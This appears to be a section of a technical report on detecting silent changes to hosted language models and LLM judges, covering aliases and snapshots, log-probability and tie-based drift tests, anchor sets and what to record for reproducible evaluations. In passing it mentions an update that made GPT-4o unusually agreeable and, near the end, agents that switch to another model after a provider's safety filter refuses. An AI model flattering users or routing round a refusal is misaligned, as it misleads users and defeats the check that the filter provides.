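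## Do hosted models change without notice, and can outsiders tell?

A judge's measured error rates can also go out of date when a provider changes the judge, or the system it grades, without changing the name. Providers make such changes and don't announce all of them. Outsiders can detect many of these changes with few resources, but they usually can't tell what changed, and they can't prove that a model hasn't changed.

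### What can change behind one name

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a hosted model's name only determines where the provider's servers send a request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make under that name into layers. At the model layer, the provider can train the weights further, replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, or quantize it (store the weights with fewer digits to save memory). At the system layer, it can edit the system prompt (standing instructions added to every request), the safety filters, the tools and documents available to the model, the limit on its reasoning, or the rules that route requests. The chatbot and the programming interface (API) may also run different versions under one name.

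The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, unlike OpenAI's own API. Together AI discloses the number format it uses to serve the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the provider hasn't publicly tied to a named version and date. An undisclosed filter change therefore counts even if the weights stay the same.

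From outside, these causes look alike, and random variation can look the same. In Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The team took this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary sampling could easily explain one new failure.

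### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version, and a snapshot is a fixed version, usually with a date in its name. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. According to Google's documentation, its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model.

Results obtained through an alias can therefore become outdated quickly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so users could not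 tell which version they had.

Pinning, or requesting a snapshot by its exact name, prevents planned replacements of this kind. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to pin a version among nine recurring faults in software that uses LLMs.

Pinning a model snapshot works only until the provider retires it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models for bias in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to access it. Promised notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and providers failed to give the promised notice in both cases Facchini could check.

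Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. An evaluator who loses access to a snapshot on one host may still find it on another, though the filters or serving software may differ.

### Does a pinned name guarantee the same model?

Facchini's fourth model was still available under its 2025 identifier. In the original audit, it decided whether to invest in startups, and how much, based on descriptions that differed only in the founder's name and university. A year later, it still invested more in founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The change in its pattern of bias was statistically significant.

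OpenAI has offered one way to check for changes, a field called system_fingerprint that identifies the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March and May 2026, using one prompt and fixed settings. The four dated snapshots they tested each returned between 37 and 163 different values, and no value accounted for more than 19% of a snapshot's responses.

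They correctly conclude that the field can't serve as a stable reference, but the variety of fingerprints doesn't show that the models were changing. Hardware or serving software can change a fingerprint while the weights stay the same, and they did not test whether the answers differed too. The field was more useful for identifying which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to the August version. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer API doesn't return it.

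The most dramatic report of a model changing under a pinned name comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate self-adapting agents. Its measure of "coupling" averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". The difference is far too large to be chance, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the surrounding software, such as a parser that no longer recognised the model's answers. The raw responses would help to distinguish the two explanations.

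*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) treats the serving date as part of the system being measured, along with the model version and request settings. This is sensible even for pinned models, because a provider can leave the weights unchanged and still change how it serves them.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared two dated snapshots of GPT-4, so it doesn't show a model changing without notice under a fixed version name. The study tested the March and June 2023 versions on the same tasks, including 50 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode. LeetCode's automatic judge ran the code and accepted 52% of the March version's answers and 10% of the June version's. Chishti and colleagues cite this as a drop "without any version change", which is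 a common misreading.

The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version had begun to wrap its code in Markdown code fences, which made the submission invalid. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the fences, the June version's success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. An 18-point difference on 50 problems is only weak evidence of improvement, but it clearly isn't a collapse in programming ability.

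Narayanan and Kapoor (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, 2023) made this objection to the study's first version, which had not checked whether the code was correct without the marks. They distinguish between a model's capability and its behaviour. Capability comes mainly from the long initial training, while fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, can change behaviour. Software that expects plain code will still break when the model adds marks, so the drop mattered to developers even though the June version could still program.

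Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised a test that asked whether a number was prime. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" while the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so in their view neither could do the task.

The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they excluded composites with a factor below 30, while the revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, and the March version got 70% of the composites right, little more than it could have by checking only the last digit. The June version no longer identified even these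 easy composites, and it answered without the step-by-step reasoning the prompt requested.

The study included a check on random variation. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, but running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's.

### A fault that ordinary evaluations missed

Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

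The fault affected some users and hosts more than others. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, and about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two evaluators testing Sonnet 4 on the same day through different hosts could therefore have been testing systems of different quality.

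Two more bugs began in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in the compiler for Google's chips, sometimes made the server drop the most probable next token.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging also hides faults that affect only some requests. If misrouted requests scored 10 points lower than others, a benchmark score would have fallen by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted and by 1.6 points at the error's peak. Either drop could pass for ordinary variation between runs. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

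### Detecting a change from one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looks for changes in the probabilities a model assigns to possible first tokens, instead of changes in its answers. This is more sensitive than checking answers because a small change to a model shifts many probabilities slightly before it changes any answer.

The prompt is the single letter "x", and the request asks for one token of output. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens as well. These vary a little between identical requests because of ordinary numerical noise, so the method averages them over several requests. If a token is missing from one response, the method assigns it the lowest value in that response. It then compares the averages from two periods:

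S = Σ |a(i) − b(i)| / K

Here a(i) and b(i) are token i's average log probabilities in the earlier and later periods, and K is the number of tokens seen. Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.30 in the first period and −0.55, −1.00 and −2.45 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15, so S, their mean, is about 0.13.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. It pools the responses from both periods, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates S each time. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.13 or more, the p-value is 0.01, and the model or the way it is served has probably changed.

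To measure how accurately their method detects changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with two others. One repeats 100 algebra questions from MMLU and tracks the accuracy on each. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares samples of longer answers. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method gives an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

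| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The accuracy advantage over the MMLU questions is small, and the 95% intervals overlap widely, but the cost advantage is clear. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume that each prompt is sent once an hour. Each test in the experiment compared ten responses per prompt with ten others, so $0.14 pays for one response per prompt every hour, but not for a complete new test every hour.

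Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each a single model as served by one provider) from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. 34 of the changes were on open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the original.

Open models also made up most of the sample. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, open models changed 34 times in 31.5 endpoint-years of monitoring and closed models 3 times in 11.3, so the rate for open models was still about four times as high. This is probably because many companies host open models, and each chooses its own hardware and number formats.

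The method found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. This is evidence only against large changes. To avoid false alarms, the team counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0, meaning the tokens' probabilities had typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but this threshold would exclude most changes that small from the counts on real endpoints.

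None of the providers confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to the team's questions, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some detections may not matter to users. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. After a detection, a fuller evaluation is therefore needed to tell whether the model has got worse.

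The main limitation is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it from a stored copy, although varying the prompt would make that harder.

### Tests that need only the text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around the access problem by looking for prompts on which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, numerical noise decides which one appears. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

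The method finds these prompts by trial and error, sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that don't always return the same first token. It samples five of them 50 times to establish a baseline, then three times at each later check. If a prompt has two equally likely first tokens, an unchanged model will return the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of that happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

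With this method, hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices reaches an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The method found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, it checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a notice in Together AI's public changelog that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The notice confirms that detection and shows that users who don't read the changelog may miss even an announced replacement.

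The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more common.

These tests compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't reveal that it was serving the wrong model from the start. For open models, evaluators can run the original weights themselves and compare the answers. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models this way in summer 2024 and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. Quantization or an added watermark can also change the distribution, so a difference doesn't prove that a provider was cheating.

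A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to detect this using only the text of the answers. Honest providers also alter a model's answers, for example with default system prompts or repetition penalties, but these choices tend to shift the whole batch, whereas partial substitution adds individual answers that are improbable for the advertised model. The test therefore looks for such outliers after allowing for a range of legitimate settings.

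### Can outsiders match a model to its published evaluation?

Companies often publish safety evaluations when they release a model. Outsiders can apply these results to the model people are using only if they know it is the one the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, checks the public documents and APIs of nine model providers for the information needed to confirm this.

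| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documented snapshots that users can pin | 5 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports its safety evaluations, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which results. Anthropic is the only provider that names the tested snapshot, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions, so they may not describe that snapshot.

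The zero in the last row reflects a demanding standard. Even a provider that named every snapshot it tested would fail unless outsiders could verify what its servers were running, because the name in an API response is only the provider's claim. The zero means that outsiders cannot match the served model to the tested one, but it does not show that any provider serves a different model from the one it tested.

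One person scored all the providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score independently, so there is no measure of how far two raters would agree. The paper also has small inconsistencies, such as giving the number of providers that document changes in a version's behaviour as both four and three. The counts in the middle of the table could shift by one or two with another rater. The zero is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

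Hosting companies can identify model versions more precisely. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies also examined, labels each deployed version with a content hash (a code calculated from its files) and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can request the same version later, but must still trust Replicate to run it.

Attestation would reduce the need for that trust. In the scheme Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the provider runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, which signs each answer together with a record of the exact software and weights in use, so any change to either would change the record. The scheme requires special hardware, a system for managing the signing keys, and the provider's cooperation. No provider in the scorecard offers it to outsiders.

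## When a score moves, has the system changed or the judge?

If a chatbot's average judge score falls from 80 in June to 74 in July, the chatbot may have got 6 points worse, or the judge may have become 6 points stricter. The chatbot may also have improved by 4 points while the judge became 10 points stricter. Collecting scores for more months doesn't help, because each month adds one number and two unknowns, the chatbot's quality and the judge's strictness. To separate them, the evaluator has to hold one constant. Evaluators who run an open model as the judge can keep its weights fixed, but those who use a provider's hosted model can't be sure it stays the same, so they need a fixed set of answers to rescore.

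The HELM leaderboard used a hosted classifier, the Perspective API, to measure how often models wrote toxic text. Each model's answers were scored only once, when the model was added. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran the same stored answers through the classifier again in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The share of answers classified as toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. The measured toxicity of another system, built to write less toxic text, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and the researchers found no announcement that explained the drop.

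### Is a newer model a better judge?

Yang and colleagues tested two ways of upgrading a judge, using a larger model (Qwen3 with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and using a later release (MiniMax-M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges matched the human labels on four datasets. GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro are extra judges from other developers.

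| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

They compared each judge with the next model using McNemar's test, which is based only on items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. After correction for 18 tests, the only significant gains were between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar (46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between MiniMax releases, and none of these changes was significant even before the correction.

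Upgrading a judge can change many of its verdicts even when its accuracy stays the same. Two judges that are each right on 80% of 1,000 pairs will disagree on 400 of them if they make entirely different mistakes. Upgrading also doesn't remove position bias. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, had the highest position flip rate of the four on LLMBar (14.7%), although the differences between the four are small enough to be due to chance.

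*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how a judge's verdicts changed when its model was replaced but its prompt stayed the same. The judges rated a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of verdicts from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct verdicts, but it must be a share of all verdicts, because accuracy fell by about 21 points, from 58% to 37%, and losing 28% of the correct verdicts would have lowered it by only 16. GPT-5 Mini therefore misjudged nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had rated correctly.

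The effect depended on the judge prompt. With a second prompt, which has the judge check a passage against a list of questions, the same upgrade raised accuracy by 6 points on one dataset and 1 point on the other. Smaller updates did less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of verdicts went from right to wrong with the first prompt. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because Yu and colleagues checked that total scores were repeatable but don't report checking individual verdicts.

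### How a new judge can differ from the old one

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three open models score 348 research proposals. They found that the right response depends on how the scores change. If the new judge scores everything a little higher or lower, the evaluator can calibrate by converting old scores to the new scale. If it ranks the items differently, no conversion will reproduce the new ranking, so the evaluator has to grade the old items again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

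The table shows the average shift in standard deviations, first on 48 proposals chosen as a test set and then on the others. The last column shows what share of the top 30% of proposals changed.

| Change of judge | Shift on test set | Shift on other proposals | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
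| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral had almost stopped telling proposals apart. It gave 93% of those outside the test set the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. A team that looked only at the average would have concluded that the judge had become more lenient. The fault was specific to the task and partly to the prompt, since the same model still separated good from bad code reviews and rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores.

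Gemma's average score shifted only slightly between versions, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Adding a constant to Gemma's old scores would have made some of them less comparable with the new ones.

The last column overstates the effect of the version changes, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6 and a second run of the same version would also have replaced some of the top 30%. Beyond that turnover, changing the version added 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

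### Fixed items as a check on the judge

An anchor set is a group of fixed items with fixed human labels that the current judge grades repeatedly. The system under test does not affect these items, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the cause is the judge or its prompt, settings or parser.

Li combines anchors with a monitor of the live system. A cheap judge scores every live answer and a stronger judge scores a sample of them, and the monitor merges the two by prediction-powered inference. At regular intervals, the strong judge also grades one anchor chosen at random. Scores run from 0 to 1 on each rubric, such as helpfulness or correctness. For each rubric, the method calculates a rescaled gap between the judge and the human label:

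g = (judge − human + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means they agree. Before monitoring starts, the judge grades all the anchors once, and the average gap becomes the baseline, q.

The method then treats each anchor as a bet that the judge has changed. The evidence starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier anchors. This version detects a judge that has become stricter. A second version, with g − q in place of q − g, detects one that has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair and the evidence has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often the team looks.

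With five rubrics and two directions, ten of these processes run at once. To keep the total risk of a false alarm to 10%, each can have a risk of 1%, so the alarm threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.10 = 100.

Suppose the judge begins to mark every anchor 0.10 lower on one rubric, so each rescaled gap falls by 0.05. If every gap had been exactly at the baseline before, a bet of 1 would multiply the evidence by 1.05 per anchor. The evidence would pass 100 after 95 anchors, since 1.05⁹⁵ is about 103. With one anchor for every five live items, that takes 475 items. A bet of 2, which is about the largest the method allows when the judge and people mostly agree, would need 49 anchors, or 245 items. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth.

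A second set of betting processes monitors the live answers. It raises an alarm when the strong judge's scores fall more than 0.05 below normal for any combination of rubric and topic. These scores also fall if the judge becomes stricter, and the live alarm may come before the anchor alarm. The method therefore waits for a fixed number of items, the guard window, before attributing the drop to the system.

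| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No change |
| Anchor alarm alone, before the live alarm, or within the guard window after it | The judge changed |
| Live alarm, with no anchor alarm by the end of the guard window | The system changed |

With a guard window of 300 items, if a live alarm at item 700 is followed by an anchor alarm at item 900, the verdict is that the judge changed. An anchor alarm at item 1,100 would fall outside the window, so the verdict would be that the system changed. When both have changed, the method is designed to report only the judge's change, because scores from a judge that has just changed aren't reliable evidence about the system.

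### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, built from two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). At item 300, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper calls this a silent version bump, although it was Li's own change and not an unannounced update by Google. The new judge raised average scores by up to 0.07.

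| Anchors | How often the judge graded one | Swap detected, HelpSteer2 | Swap detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Another table in the paper lists the 60 of 60 result as 97%, probably because it does not count as detections two runs in which the alarm came before the swap.

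The smallest design had little chance of succeeding. Only 900 items followed the swap, so at one anchor per 20 items the new judge graded 45 anchors. A rise of 0.07 moves the rescaled gap by 0.035. With a bet of 2 and no noise, each grading would multiply the evidence by 1.07, so it would reach only 1.07⁴⁵, or about 21. The number of anchor gradings limits how fast evidence can build up, so having 200 anchors helps little if the judge rarely grades them.

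With this swap, the method never attributed the judge's change to the system, partly because the live monitor checks only for falling scores and the new judge raised them. A harder test kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. On HelpSteer2, this lowered the average score on four of the five rubrics by 0.04 to 0.15.

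The table shows the number of runs in which the system was wrongly blamed. The system had also got worse in half of the 120 runs on each dataset, and blaming the judge counted as correct in those runs too.

| Guard window | Wrongly blamed the system, HelpSteer2 | Wrongly blamed the system, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

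Results were better on TL;DR because the strict prompt lowered scores more there, by 0.10 to 0.23, so the anchor alarm went off sooner. The only drawback of a wider guard window is that the team has to wait longer before it can attribute a score change to the system.

Making the live monitor more sensitive without grading more anchors increases the risk of mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the system. On HelpSteer2, with a guard window of 50 items, the share of runs with this error rose from 3% to 33% as the strong judge graded more of the live answers. The stricter judge triggered the live alarm sooner, but the anchor alarm came no faster.

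The method is less reliable at detecting when the system itself has got worse. When only the system declined, the method detected this in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. Most of the other runs raised no alarm, but two on each dataset attributed the change to the judge.

Li also tried what the paper calls the industry's usual practice, a significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent anchors, repeated after every new anchor. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping windows aren't independent, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows with each test. A team that prefers an ordinary test should fix the dates of its checks in advance and correct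 for their number.

### Do the anchors need human labels?

In the best-performing design, the judge calls cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every live answer. That figure excludes the human labels, which both datasets already had. If three people each spend three minutes per anchor, labelling 200 anchors takes 30 hours of work in total.

A team doesn't need those labels just to detect a change. For one anchor, the change in the gap is

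(judge now − human) − (judge at the start − human) = judge now − judge at the start

and the human label cancels out. Comparing each anchor's new score with the same judge's first score for it therefore detects the same shift without labels. It is probably more sensitive too. Li's method compares each anchor's gap with the average gap of the whole set, so an anchor on which the judge and people have always disagreed adds noise. Subtracting the anchor's own first score removes that noise.

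In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and a second collection in English. The average score shifted by up to 133 points between older and newer models, and it shifted in all five comparisons. A paired check on 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

Human labels are needed to tell whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one, and to correct its scores. In Sunkavalli's data, a school that changed judges between two year groups could have seen a false 133-point decline in writing. Calibrating both versions on human-graded essays reduced it to 0.1 points. Between 30 and 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which adjusting the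 average can't fix. A team with little money for labels can therefore use unlabelled anchors to watch for changes and pay for human grading only when the scores move.

### When anchors go out of date

People's standards change, so labels from two years ago may no longer describe what users want. Li notes that this makes disagreement between the judge and the anchors harder to interpret, and recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. Comparing the judge's new scores with its first ones avoids this problem, because a change in people's standards doesn't affect the comparison.

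The answers being judged also change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on answers from current models have difficulty with answers from later ones. An unchanged judge can therefore become less accurate on live answers. A frozen anchor set won't reveal this, and it also won't reveal that developers have raised a system's score by optimising against the judge.

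Even with the same judges, anchors can misstate the size of a shift if they don't resemble the live material. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma's shift was nearly three times as large on the test set as on the other proposals. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the test set understated the shift instead, with the new judge 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the test set and 0.73 stricter on the rest. Calibrating on the test set still cut the share of pass-or-fail decisions that differed between the two versions from 33% to 19%, but more than half of the disagreement remained.

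A newer judge may also have seen public anchors in training, a problem that private anchors avoid. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals by title, while Qwen 3.5 recognised only 12%. The two versions' scores also differed more on the recognised proposals, but these were older and had higher scores to begin with, so familiarity may not be the cause.

A team can renew an anchor set by replacing perhaps a quarter of its items at a time with recent answers. If the same judge grades the outgoing and incoming items on the same day, the team can tell whether a shift in scores comes from the new items or from a change in the judge.

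### Grading stored answers with both judges

Before a planned change of judge, a team can grade a set of stored answers with both the old judge and the new one. Testing organisations have long done this with human markers. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes having current markers regrade papers from an earlier exam to check whether marking standards have drifted. In TIMSS 2019, an international school survey, old and new marks for grade 4 mathematics answers matched exactly 97% of the time on average (TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center, *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items*).

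The choice of answers affects the result. Donoghue and Sgammato describe two common designs in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. One takes equal numbers of answers from each score level, and the other takes them in proportion to how often each score occurred. Equal numbers are better for finding a change like Gemma's, which affected weak and strong work differently. But the plain average of an equal-numbers sample doesn't describe the whole set, so the team has to weight each level by its real frequency before using the result to link two series.

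To tell whether the system or an LLM judge has changed, evaluators mostly need to keep the system's answers. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how its Inspect harness can grade a stored log with a different judge without rerunning the system under test. By default, Inspect adds the new scores alongside the old ones instead of replacing them.

The average difference between the old and new judges' scores on the same answers links the two series of scores. Suppose the differences on single answers have a standard deviation of 12 points on a 100-point scale. With 100 answers, the average difference has a standard error of 1.2 points and a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, and this uncertainty affects every comparison between scores from before and after the change. If the team changes judges four times and links each judge only to the next, the standard error between the first and last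 judges doubles to 2.4 points. Having every new judge grade one common set of answers avoids this build-up, as long as that set still resembles the live answers.

A link measured on old answers may not hold for new ones. In the support-chatbot example at the start of the report, the change of judge added 4 points to the March answers but only 1 point to the longer September answers. If both judges are available, the team can grade both sets with each judge and see the difference. Once the provider has retired the old judge, the team can no longer learn how that judge would have scored the September answers. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable on the host between the Portuguese and the English essays, so the study has no scores from that judge for the English essays.

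A link also doesn't help with a judge like the new Mistral, whose scores hardly vary, and it doesn't show which of two judges is closer to people's opinions. Teams can only use a link if they know the judge has changed, so to catch silent updates they need to rescore the same stored answers with the judge at regular intervals. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard rescore a fixed control set every time it adds a model, and rescore all the earlier models if the results have moved. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends repeating the check after any change of provider, version, numerical precision or sampling settings, and on a regular schedule, such as quarterly, for long studies.

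## What must be fixed and recorded so that others can repeat an evaluation?

An evaluator can regrade old answers with a new judge only if they have the saved answers and enough detail to run the judge in the same way. SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a benchmark of 124 questions about how existing software works, shows how much detail that takes. Coding agents answer the questions, and a judge checks the answers against 1,306 criteria. In the version current in November 2026, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, each agent gets three attempts at each question, and the judge, GPT-6 Luna at its "xhigh" effort setting, votes five times on each criterion. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

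A stranger who wanted to repeat one agent's score would need everything in this table.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact items and criteria | A rerun uses another subset or an older wording |
| Test prompt, with any instructions the agent software adds | A new release of the software changes the test |
| Judge prompt | Verdicts shift with the wording |
| Dated versions of both models | The same name leads to a newer model |
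| Sampling and effort settings, number of attempts and votes | A rerun is noisier, or tests a weaker configuration |
| Parser and fallback rule | Unreadable answers count as failures in one run and drop out of the other |
| Raw answers and verdicts | Nobody can regrade the answers or find a parsing fault |
| Harness version | A changed scoring rule looks like a changed model |
| Provider and hardware | Cut-off answers and timeouts look like wrong answers |
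| Dates | Nobody can match a strange score to an outage or an update |

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, covers much of this list. It publishes the questions, the criteria and the judge's configuration, and explains how it treats failures. Attempts that crash or run out of time score zero. If a provider's safety filter blocks an attempt, the company reruns it up to ten times before scoring it zero. Some agents switch to another model after a refusal, and the completed attempt still counts, so part of an agent's score can come from a different model. The methodology identifies the judge by name and effort level but not by date, and it doesn't mention releasing the agents' answers.

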